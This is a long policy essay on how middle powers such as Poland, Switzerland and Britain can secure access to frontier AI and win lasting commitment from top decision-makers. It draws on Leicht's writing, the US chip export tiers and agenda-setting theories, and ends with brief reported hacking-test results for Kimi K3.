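# Building national buy-in for AI strategy among top-level decision-makers in middle powers

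## Middle powers, frontier AI and what political buy-in means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Other countries, including rich ones such as Japan, Germany, Britain and Canada, buy access from abroad and need foreign chips to run any models they host at home. Writers on AI policy call these countries middle powers. Since about 2025, a loose community of researchers, officials, think tanks and advocates has argued that the leaders of these countries underrate both the speed of AI progress and their own dependence on it. This community wants political buy-in, which means support shown through decisions that require leaders to give something up, not just through speeches and strategy papers. Whether its members get that support, and whether it lasts after the minister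 they persuaded has left, depends partly on things that have little to do with AI, such as who controls the budget and what else the prime minister has to deal with.

### Which countries count

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2018) applied the term to AI early on, giving Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea as examples of prosperous, technically advanced countries with small or medium populations. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later tied the term more closely to the AI industry. His June 2025 essay *The Awareness Gap* used it to mean advanced economies with no strong independent standing in AI, and offered the G20 minus the United States and China as a rough proxy, with Britain as first among equals. That group includes Russia, which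 is under an American arms embargo, and leaves out Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), although the UAE is Leicht's own best example of a middle power that acted shrewdly.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, drop wealth as a criterion because it excludes countries whose AI rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues count a country as a middle power if it carries weight as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks, and if no company headquartered there had trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026, on outside estimates. They use the definition of a frontier model in California's Senate Bill 53, which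 is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France and Canada count as middle powers because the models of their leading developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, fall below that threshold.

The two definitions suit different questions, because Leicht is interested in which countries could bargain for AI, and Schwab and colleagues in which could regulate it. For studying buy-in, it makes sense to combine them and define a middle power as an economically advanced or regionally influential state, outside the United States and China, that hosts no developer of frontier AI. Chatham House, the London think tank, adds an aim to its definition, by which middle powers cannot compete with the two leaders but still seek to influence how AI develops. That is awkward for a study of buy-in, because whether a country's leaders have that aim is still in question.

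### Compute and access

Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and forecasts that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. National projects elsewhere often cost in the low billions. Many governments have responded with plans for "sovereign AI", meaning national control over some part of the technology (chips, data centres, models or applications). Chatham House concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete independence but can gain a degree of control.

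That leaves access, the ability of a country's government and firms to use frontier AI that others have built. They can pay to use a model remotely on its developer's servers. They can host the model in a domestic data centre, if the developer allows its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to be stored there. Or they can buy chips and run whatever models they can obtain. The US government can block each route separately. Leicht warned in 2025 that controls on hosting and remote use might follow those on chips, and in June 2026 a US order stopped foreign use of two models developed by Anthropic.

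Access also comes in grades. In an interview on 19 June 2026 with Reed, a host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht distinguished three. The lowest is commercial parity, under which a country's firms can buy the same models as American firms. The next is access through restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations a model that it withholds from general sale. The highest is the access that the American government has. Leicht thinks a country might secure commercial parity by hosting data centres for an American developer. For the higher grades, its firms and agencies would also have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. Each of these exchanges is an access trade-off, in which a government gives up money, tax revenue, electricity, regulatory freedom or diplomatic capital to secure access.

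### The awareness gap

Leicht argues that a government that needs access can fail to bargain for it because its leaders do not know how much they need it. American negotiators have more leverage than their counterparts and a better idea of what a deal is worth to the other side. Leicht thinks this does not suit Washington, because a government that foresees no great need for AI will not make the large and lasting concessions that could support a stable alliance. He compares Washington's position to selling Nvidia shares in 2015, when there were buyers, but at a price that did not reflect the company's future growth.

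He expected ignorance to harm everyone. Once demand for AI becomes obvious, a country with no infrastructure may accept Chinese help on terms that lock it in. Or it may try to slow AI down, for example by restricting exports of the Dutch machines that chipmaking depends on. It may also lose jobs to automation while the resulting profits and the tax on them go abroad.

Leicht also did not expect the problem to resolve itself. He thought countries would fall behind a little every month, with no single piece of news bad enough to alarm anyone. He had earlier been somewhat more hopeful, as had some of his allies. In early 2026, after the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he admitted in *The Delhi Gap* that he and others had long assumed progress in the models would be enough to convince decision-makers, and that this hope was misplaced.

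Leicht's account of Delhi also exposes a weakness in the idea. Many of the delegates in it already had opinions about AI. They thought that capabilities had reached a plateau or soon would, that most of the profit would go to those who used AI across the economy, and that a "good enough" domestic model would serve for almost everything. They distrusted American companies that had an obvious interest in the sale, and they believed that buyers had the upper hand. A minister who reasons this way is aware of AI but disagrees with Leicht about it. The belief in a plateau looks weaker now, because by June 2026 American officials regarded a commercial model's hacking ability as a reason to restrict it. It is less clear how valuable it is to be at the very front. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a lag of a few months might matter little in the near term for industrial research, because a new product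 can take two years to leave the production line.

A briefing can inform a leader who knows little about AI, but it does much less to persuade one who has considered the arguments and disagrees, or who distrusts the person giving the briefing. Leicht reports that visits from the heads of AI companies left many European policymakers more wary of grand claims. He concludes that efforts to persuade leaders have to be local, with arguments fitted to each country's politics and made by people with no commercial interest.

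### The chip export tiers

Leicht's main piece of evidence is the reaction to an American rule on chip exports. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips without restriction. Countries under American arms embargoes, China and Russia among them, could buy none. All the rest went into a middle tier, whose terms appear in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

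- a ceiling of about 50,000 advanced chips per country, which according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was to run through 2027;
- double that ceiling for a government that signed an agreement aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States;
- up to 320,000 chips over two years for a trusted company that met American security standards;
- no licence, and no effect on the ceiling, for orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips.

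The rule exempted ten European Union member states. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 that were not exempt, including Austria, Portugal and Poland. Leicht thought that any government with a clear view of where AI was heading would have treated this as urgent. Instead, he wrote, the rule drew "no meaningful public reaction" and got no major attention at the highest political levels of the countries it affected.

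Leaders in Poland, the EU and Switzerland objected to the US decision to restrict access to AI chips. Polish President Andrzej Duda complained publicly that it would harm the country, and Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski called it incomprehensible; Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collects these and other protests. Within two days, a Polish undersecretary had raised the decision with the American ambassador, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). In Brussels, the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* told Washington that the EU was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk". Swissinfo reported that the Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, was in talks to overturn the decision before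 the end of January. By April, his officials had hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

The reaction was still mild for a measure that could cap a country's AI industry, but ignorance is only one possible explanation. A Polish deputy minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that Poland was using less than 10% of its allowance (Notes from Poland, *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries*, 2025), so the limit would do no harm for two years and was a long-term problem. The administration behind the rule had a week left in office, so it was reasonable to wait for the next one. The middle powers with the most to spend had nothing to protest about, since Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France, Germany and Australia are all on the list of exempt countries that Swissinfo published,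 and their silence is therefore very weak evidence of what their leaders understood.

A narrower version of Leicht's claim still holds. Most of the objections came from ministers and officials, who complained and asked for explanations. Under the rule, governments could double their ceiling by signing the agreement, but they had only four months to consider it. Leicht contrasts these governments with the UAE, which had money for chips and energy to run them and, by his account, got Washington to change the rules to suit it. A year later he described the same deal more soberly, as a struggle in which the UAE could ask for little beyond the chips.

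US policy also changed. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, gave as one reason the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule formally remained in place but was not enforced, and officials withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*. The department did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, as Gayed (2026) told investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. That month, a new rule required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception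 for American-owned buyers, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Who decides in a cabinet government

The Polish episode also shows how little a digital minister can do alone. Gawkowski, who was both deputy prime minister and minister for digital affairs, responded to the tiers by asking the foreign minister to act, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Officials from three ministries (digital affairs, foreign affairs, and development and technology) met a State Department envoy on 16 January, according to a government reply to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The envoy hinted at a review but gave no details.

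In a cabinet government, ministers answer jointly for policy, but each controls only one department's money and legal powers. The head of government sets the agenda and settles disputes between departments. The finance ministry decides what gets money and for how many years, and must approve tax concessions. The foreign ministry handles relations with Washington, while the security ministries and agencies handle intelligence sharing and the vetting required for access to restricted models. Other departments usually control electricity and planning permission. The digital ministry writes the AI strategy, and AI experts tend to find their first sympathetic audience there, but it can offer very little of what a foreign government or company would want in exchange for access.

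Middle powers seeking access to chips also have to negotiate with finance and security officials rather than digital ministers. BIS (2026) described the chip rule of November 2026 as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. A middle power that wants an exemption needs someone who can speak to those institutions and trade concessions across policy areas.

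Finance ministries are the hardest audience. Leicht contrasted them with digital ministries when he discussed a frontier model that several middle powers would fund together. He said that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy a share, because the project has no clear business case and is exposed to American pressure. That is an extreme request, and a treasury may be more receptive to a smaller one. But the objection that nobody can show how the money would be recovered applies to cheaper proposals too.

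### Attention, cost and duration

Leicht sets two demanding conditions for progress. AI has to win top leaders' attention over competing issues, and they have to accept serious trade-offs to gain access. He gives little weight to new "AI strategy units" and big announcements, which may indicate some awareness but don't show how much AI matters to a government relative to its other concerns. He would judge governments "by their deeds". His argument yields three tests, which are whether the leader gave the issue attention, whether the government accepted such trade-offs, and whether the commitment lasted.

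Attention has to come from someone who can overrule a department. Duda's complaint does not quite qualify, because Poland's president is head of state but does not run the government. A better sign is a prime minister raising access to AI with an American president, or taking the decision away from a reluctant ministry.

Headline sums for AI often overstate what a government is spending. In January 2025 the Polish government announced 4.5 billion zloty for an AI fund, but Notes from Poland relays a newspaper's finding that this was mainly EU money that Poland would have spent anyway, and not all of it on AI. The £14 billion that Chatham House associates with Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan is inward investment, so companies are spending it. In such cases a government may still make concessions, such as giving up tax revenue or moving a data centre ahead of other users in the queue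 for electricity, and these are what to look for. The Swiss lobbying contract was a real expense, though a small one, and it may also have covered lobbying on American tariffs.

Duration is the hardest test to apply because so much of the record is recent. Support is durable if it survives a budget round, a change of minister and a change of government. The stability of the partner country's policy also matters. Standerski complained that the American tiers ran to 2027 but a new administration could change the whole system, which made it hard to plan public purchases. That uncertainty gives a finance minister a fair reason to refuse a ten-year commitment.

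A government can fail the cost test after studying the case for paying and rejecting it. It can also pass all three tests while pursuing a bad policy. Leicht, for example, worries about governments that try to build their own frontier model and, by the time they discover it will not work, have staked too much on it politically to stop.

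## Theories of how an issue reaches a head of government and stays there

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a government to choose one proposal over its competitors and formally adopt it. Durable support also requires the policy to survive after the people who adopted it leave office. Most of the classic theories of why governments act on some problems and not others come from American domestic politics, so they fit a cabinet government imperfectly. They are still useful because each implies a testable claim about AI.

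### Limited attention and sudden shifts

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that governments usually have too much information, whereas Leicht's awareness gap suggests that leaders have too little. Agencies, lobbyists, academics and journalists press information on governments, some of it solid and some heavily biased, and governments have difficulty sorting it. As a result, they rarely respond in proportion to the evidence, ignoring some signals and giving others too much weight.

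In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain that people can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, and that governments get round this limit by dividing their work among communities of specialists. These specialists handle thousands of issues in parallel, mostly out of public view, and make small adjustments. Large changes tend to happen in the institutions at the top, which take up a few prominent issues at a time. In the United States, these institutions are Congress and the presidency. The prime minister's office and the cabinet have much the same role in a cabinet government.

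Some specialist communities become what Baumgartner and Jones call policy monopolies, in which an institution is in charge and a simple, attractive image justifies leaving it in charge. While the image holds, outsiders see no reason to intervene and pressure for change dies down. If the image changes, new people feel entitled to take part, and their arrival attracts others. The monopoly over American nuclear power policy lasted while people associated nuclear power with economic progress and expertise, and it began to collapse when opponents linked nuclear power with danger.

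Crime policy shows how fast policy can change once an issue gains attention. Around 1968, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime act that year, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and the issue returned to the specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the main cause.

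In many middle powers, the digital ministry comes closest to having a monopoly on AI, supported by an image of AI as a source of innovation and growth. If the theory is right, more briefings within that circle will produce more strategy papers and small programmes. A large commitment would come suddenly, and only when people at the top begin to see access to AI as a question of security or economic dependence. Spending that rose smoothly as the models improved would count against the theory. The theory is of little help in predicting timing. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to landslides on a sandpile, where each new grain may do nothing or may bring down the slope. They also warn that reaching the top is necessary for major change but does not guarantee it.

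### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) deals with what has to be ready when attention arrives. Kingdon, an American political scientist, drew on more than 240 interviews, mainly about federal health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

- the problem stream, in which people come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with;
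- the policy stream, in which specialists develop and refine proposals;
- the politics stream, which includes elections, changes of government and the national mood.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the problem, policy and politics streams. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain why waiting for a leader to notice a problem before looking for a solution often fails. Attention tends to move to something else before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the leader takes an interest.

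According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon, a policy window can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single proposal emerges. The American chip tiers fit this account quite well, because the decision to withdraw them removed the most urgent reason for Poland and Switzerland to find an answer. An order like the June 2026 one, which the United States later lifted, could open and close a window in the same way.

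For AI, this implies that governments with a costed proposal ready will commit money after an access shock, while others will only issue statements. Experts would then do their most valuable work in quiet periods, by drafting the proposal, finding a department willing to run it and answering the treasury's objections. The theory's weakness is that analysts usually identify windows afterwards, so if nothing passes, they can always say the window never opened. A fair test would record which governments had a proposal ready before the shock.

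### The issue-attention cycle

Public attention also fades on its own. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes five stages it usually passes through. First, a problem alarms only some experts and interest groups. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that government can solve the problem quickly. Third, people learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Fourth, they become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. Fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that government set up when attention peaked almost always survive.

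Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not intrinsically exciting. Access to frontier AI seems to fit. Relatively few firms and agencies would notice its loss immediately, buying from American suppliers suits most customers, and export licences are a dull subject. Enthusiasm would probably rise after a shock and drop sharply around the time the finance ministry calculates the cost. The effect of AI on jobs might not follow the cycle, because most of the population could feel it.

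Downs relied on his impressions, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came when public concern was highest or just afterwards. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity fell after the peak decade but was still on average 66% higher than before it, so attention did not return to its earlier level.

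However, Peters and Hogwood counted organisations, and accept that a reorganisation can rearrange government units without changing what they do. These results suggest that Leicht is slightly too dismissive of new AI units that have their own staff, budget and legal basis, since such units tend to keep an issue on the agenda. The results do not show that a government with such a unit will pay for access.

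### When leaders turn to experts

Haas's theory concerns the moment when a leader asks for advice. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas suggests that they can be distinguished from an interest group because they would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

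Uncertainty gives such a community a chance to influence policy. A leader who does not understand a problem cannot easily tell which outcome would serve the country's interest, or even which would be politically advantageous. But leaders do not always realise how little they understand, and Haas writes that it often takes a crisis or shock before they break with habit and consult the experts. The experts can then explain causes and likely consequences, show how the issue connects with others, help the government work out its interests, and draft policies. Their influence lasts longer if some of them get posts in the bureaucracy.

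Leaders also consult experts for less flattering reasons. They may want support for a decision they have already made, or someone to share the blame if it goes wrong. Information about risks can help them justify waiting until the problem is somebody else's responsibility. A minister who commissions a review of AI may therefore be looking for a reason not to act.

For AI, Haas's account implies that demand for experts will jump after a shock, and that experts who take jobs in government will keep their influence longer than those who only give briefings. Haas also warns that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the question. People with serious credentials disagree about whether AI capabilities will keep rising quickly, and those who expect them to rise disagree about whether a middle power should buy access, build its own models or concentrate on regulation. Some also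 work for companies that would profit from their advice. By Haas's definition, the loose community that wants leaders to take AI seriously is probably several communities, and a minister can choose the one whose advice is most convenient.

The evidence for the theory is also narrow. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most researchers have applied the theory only to groups of scientists and studied single cases, which reveal little about how often experts fail.

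### Insuring access: a worked example

A simple calculation shows how far expert advice can go. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government can insure its access to frontier AI for £1bn a year over five years, perhaps by reserving capacity and meeting a supplier's security conditions. Without insurance, it might lose access from year four, and the loss would cost the country £50bn. Suppose the insurance works perfectly, and ignore the usual discount for later costs and benefits.

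The insurance costs £5bn in total and losing access would cost £50bn, so the insurance breaks even when the probability of losing access is 10%. A minister who puts the risk at 4% sees an expected loss of £2bn and should refuse to pay. If experts convince the same minister that the risk is 20%, the expected loss rises to £10bn and the insurance is worth buying. Information can also change other parts of the calculation. If engineers report that the insurance would work only half the time, the break-even probability rises to 20%.

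A minister who counts only the first two years, because an election or a reshuffle is coming, sees £2bn of cost and no benefit. Better information about the risk makes no difference, because even a certain loss in year four falls outside those two years. By the start of year three, a minister looking two years ahead would count that loss, but this helps only if the government can still buy protection in time. It could perhaps sign a contract in time, but a data centre and its power supply would take longer.

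Doubts about whether a policy will last make it harder to justify starting it, even for a far-sighted minister. If there is an even chance that a successor will cancel the scheme after two years and leave the country unprotected, the expected cost falls to £3.5bn, halfway between £2bn and £5bn, but the scheme prevents the loss only half the time. The break-even probability therefore rises from 10% to 14%.

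Only institutions can deal with these problems. A government can sign a contract that is expensive to cancel, or fund the scheme outside the annual budget. It can set up an independent body to report every year on the country's dependence, so that neglect is embarrassing now rather than in year four. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 attempted something similar. Or the government can arrange for some benefits to come early. If the scheme also gave hospitals and firms services worth more than £1bn a year from the start, even the short-sighted minister would want it, whatever the risk of a cut-off.

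### Policies that create their own defenders

Early benefits also matter because they give people something to defend. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, argues that policies reshape later politics by giving political actors resources and incentives, as well as information and cues that affect how they interpret events. A grant for computing time, for example, gives a university laboratory a reason to lobby for next year's grant. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes this cumulative effect as increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes it more attractive to continue than to turn back.

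Eric Patashnik, another American political scientist, studied why this happens to some policies and not others. His *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because airlines reorganised their businesses around it and the old regulator closed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did much worse. It removed many tax breaks to benefit taxpayers in general, but they had no organisation to protect the reform, and Congress gradually added new tax breaks.

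Access insurance has the same weakness as the tax reform. When it works, access is not cut off, and nobody thanks their MP for that. Support is therefore likely to last longer where identifiable groups, such as research laboratories, hospitals or a region with a new data centre, would lose something if the government stopped paying. Such groups can also keep a bad policy going, since a national AI company that depends on subsidies will have defenders whether or not its models are good.

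### Bargains that must also pass at home

A leader who wants access has to bargain with a foreign government or company as well as with colleagues. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and then each must get it ratified at home. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision the agreement depends on, including a vote in parliament or the cooperation of a ministry or trade union. Each side's win-set is the range of agreements that would get enough support at home, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

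Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States committed to removing controls on domestic oil prices. The governments carried out almost all of these commitments. Putnam found that in each country a faction already wanted what foreigners were asking for but had been too weak to get it. In Japan, the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure against the Ministry of Finance. One finance official attributed the result to 70% foreign pressure and 30% internal politics, while a trade official guessed that the split was even.

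If access deals work the same way, an American offer or threat will move a reluctant treasury only where another ministry or an industry already wants the deal. It would help experts to find that faction before negotiations begin. Bonn is only one case, though, and Putnam accepts that it is hard to know what the governments would have done without the summit.

Putnam's theory also complicates Leicht's argument about awareness. A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it weakens the negotiator because the other side knows it can demand more. A leader who can honestly say that parliament would reject the terms may get better ones. By Putnam's logic, a government whose entire political class has announced that it cannot do without frontier AI will also bargain badly, even if it understands what access is worth.

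Leaders also risk what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which they make a promise in good faith and then fail to get it through at home. For example, a prime minister might offer an American developer priority for electricity and then discover that the energy regulator or the local council will not allow it, which would make the developer trust the next offer less.

### The dispute over public salience

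In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) argues, mainly with the United States in mind, that experts should not make AI as prominent as possible with the public. Salience is the attention an issue gets relative to competing issues. Leicht expects that once some aspect of AI becomes highly salient, ordinary party politics will take it over, and policy will depend less on its merits.

Leicht starts from the difficulty of seeing what AI is doing. Its benefits, such as higher productivity or faster drug discovery, are spread widely and hard to trace, while job losses at a particular firm are obvious. People will therefore attach existing grievances to AI, and may blame it for unemployment that has other causes. Politicians will fit it into campaigns they were already running. Leicht's example is Senator Bernie Sanders, whose call for a pause on AI grew out of his long fight against corporate power.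 The success of such a proposal then depends on how voters feel about the economy and democratic socialism, which AI experts can neither predict nor control.

Leicht thinks salience works well for blocking a measure, because its opponents need not agree on an alternative. Where salience is unavoidable, he advises experts to prepare sensible proposals that politicians can adopt when they need them. But for policies that have to be precise, such as frontier safety rules and international treaties, he wants specialists to compromise quietly and keep the subject out of campaigns for as long as they can. He admits he is troubled by the democratic objection that this delays the public's say, but answers that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution first and let voters judge the result.

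An obvious objection is that nothing expensive gets through without public pressure. Leicht concedes this for large-scale redistribution, and also concedes that nobody has control over issues that need both precise policy and public attention. Access deals may well be such an issue, since they are expensive and their security terms and hosting arrangements have to be right. Some campaigners say that companies will block quiet compromise, but Leicht argues that the threat of populist regulation gives companies a reason to settle early. That may be true of regulation, but it helps little with access, where the main obstacle is often a treasury that does not want to pay and faces no political threat if voters ignore the issue.

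The older theories support a weaker version of the reply. Baumgartner and colleagues hold that an issue must reach the top of government before major change can happen, but public concern is only one way to get it there. Germany's expensive 1978 stimulus came about because supporters inside the government worked for it in secret and used foreign pressure to overcome the opposition. Baumgartner and colleagues also expect decisions that face few institutional obstacles to reflect public priorities more fully, so public concern about AI should appear in speeches and hearings well before it appears in a budget.

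Some more direct evidence fits neither side's view well. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports a test, across several countries, of competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action, contrary to the hope that salience will produce pressure. They also reduced support for the more extreme petitions, whereas Leicht's argument implies more polarisation. However, the test covered only jobs and automation, and people might react differently to losing a service they use every day.

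It may also be too late to keep AI out of public debate. The introduction to ChinaTalk's later interview with Leicht, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, describes protests against data centres across the United States and a level of salience that feels very different from six months earlier. A middle power can probably negotiate prices and security terms in private, but if it also has to offer land and electricity, people living near the site will find out, and ministers will need a public case for the deal before then.

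## Strategic analyses: what leaders are asked to pay for

Ministers who look for that public case will find that experts disagree about what the country should buy. The policy literature of 2025 and 2026 contains six main proposals, which cost from a few million dollars to $500 billion. The experts disagree mostly because they make different guesses about how far the best models will stay ahead of cheap ones and how reliable a supplier the United States will be.

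### Buying frontier AI under contract

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with the big American developers. An agreement would supply models to the government and set guarantees for the contracts that the country's firms then sign. Customers abroad now rely mostly on subscriptions, remote access and free models. Young companies that are still experimenting with their prices and products set the terms for the first two.

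Leicht sorts the risks by severity, because protection against one may be useless or needlessly expensive against another. A developer might raise its prices or withhold its best model, in which case a country needs data centres and software that also work with a competitor's models. A developer can easily move computing capacity from foreign customers to its own training runs, so it might ration supply, much as OPEC does with oil. Nobody can stockpile AI, so Leicht suggests buying from data centres in several countries and keeping some capacity at home. The US government might also cut a country off altogether. Leicht thinks that full insurance against this would bankrupt a country before the emergency came. He would settle for secure domestic data centres for national security work, plus a second-rank developer such as Mistral that European allies keep in business as a joint fallback.

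This is a cheap way to get frontier AI, since most of the bill is for services that firms would buy anyway. But it assumes that a contract will hold when the American government wants to override it. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey point out that when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, customers had no notice and usually no remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. They therefore want governments to seek assurances from Washington itself, like those that countries negotiate for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. But the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which Leicht considers the closest agreement to the right model, has stalled.

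### Data centres in exchange for access

A country can improve its position by offering something in return. The research group Forethought suggests that middle powers build secure data centres with frontier AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access to the companies' models. The companies have a reason to agree because the deal would give them more leverage with the US government, which has threatened Anthropic for refusing to let its systems be used for mass surveillance. A middle power could realistically hope for commercial parity with American firms.

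Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Private investors may cover much of that, but the host country still has to find the electricity and land, and often gives up tax revenue. The UAE, which is getting a five-gigawatt campus, also accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, one of which is alignment with a superpower. Alignment is quick and may be the most rational choice for a country with acute security threats. However, Chatham House also warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to adopt the superpower's standards and regulations.

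The weak point is that running a model on local soil doesn't secure access to it. The June 2026 order required a licence before Anthropic could provide the two models to any foreign person anywhere, so a data centre outside Paris would have been no protection. Hosting gives a government something to bargain with after a cut-off, but it doesn't keep the model running. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the exchange entirely. She mocks the idea that Europe must beg for access by offering permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and expects integration with American developers only to deepen Europe's dependence on them.

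### Supply-chain bottlenecks

Some middle powers make things that American AI companies cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that advanced chipmaking requires, South Korea produces high-bandwidth memory, and Japan produces other chipmaking equipment. A government could threaten to withhold such goods if Washington cut off its country's access to AI models. This costs little money because the industries already exist, but it risks retaliation.

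In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj writes that ASML gave Europe almost no real leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because Washington can respond through security, finance or trade. guywj proposes a coalition that pools its bottlenecks, adding Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. guywj accepts that the coalition might not hold together when Washington offers individual members private deals, but sees this as a reason to try it before anything more expensive.

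Leicht told Reed that he prefers a less confrontational version. If AI designs new drugs, somebody still has to test them and build the factories that make them, and countries that are good at this could make themselves hard to do without. Even then, the United States would have more leverage and a reason to bring the factories home.

### Fast adoption

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. These countries have working bureaucracies and industries to transform, and need not spend money competing to build models, a race they were never going to win.

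The sacrifices asked of leaders are mostly political. Leicht told Reed that labour markets have to become more flexible, so that workers can move to the tasks that AI does badly. In his example, a government might let unemployment rise to between 6% and 10% during the adjustment, or protect existing jobs and hold the rate at 5% for a year or two, until uncompetitive firms collapse and it reaches 15%. Few ministers will want to accept higher unemployment now because of a forecast that protecting jobs would lead to worse unemployment later.

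Adoption also depends on continued access. Forethought argues that heavy use offers protection, because an AI company loses more by cutting off a large customer. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that foreign revenue makes withdrawal commercially unattractive, but they note that a government order overrode that incentive in June 2026. Businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their production systems saw work stop mid-task. Adoption therefore increases the harm a cut-off would do to both sides, and the customer may well suffer more.

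### Open-weight models as a hedge

Some developers, most prominently Chinese ones, publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. No foreign government can switch off a copy already in a domestic data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build the capacity to run such models for government and critical infrastructure. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and a body to test models would cost tens of millions a year.

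The value of the hedge depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is a capable general-purpose model, but British and American government testers found that it was well behind the leading American models at hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance.

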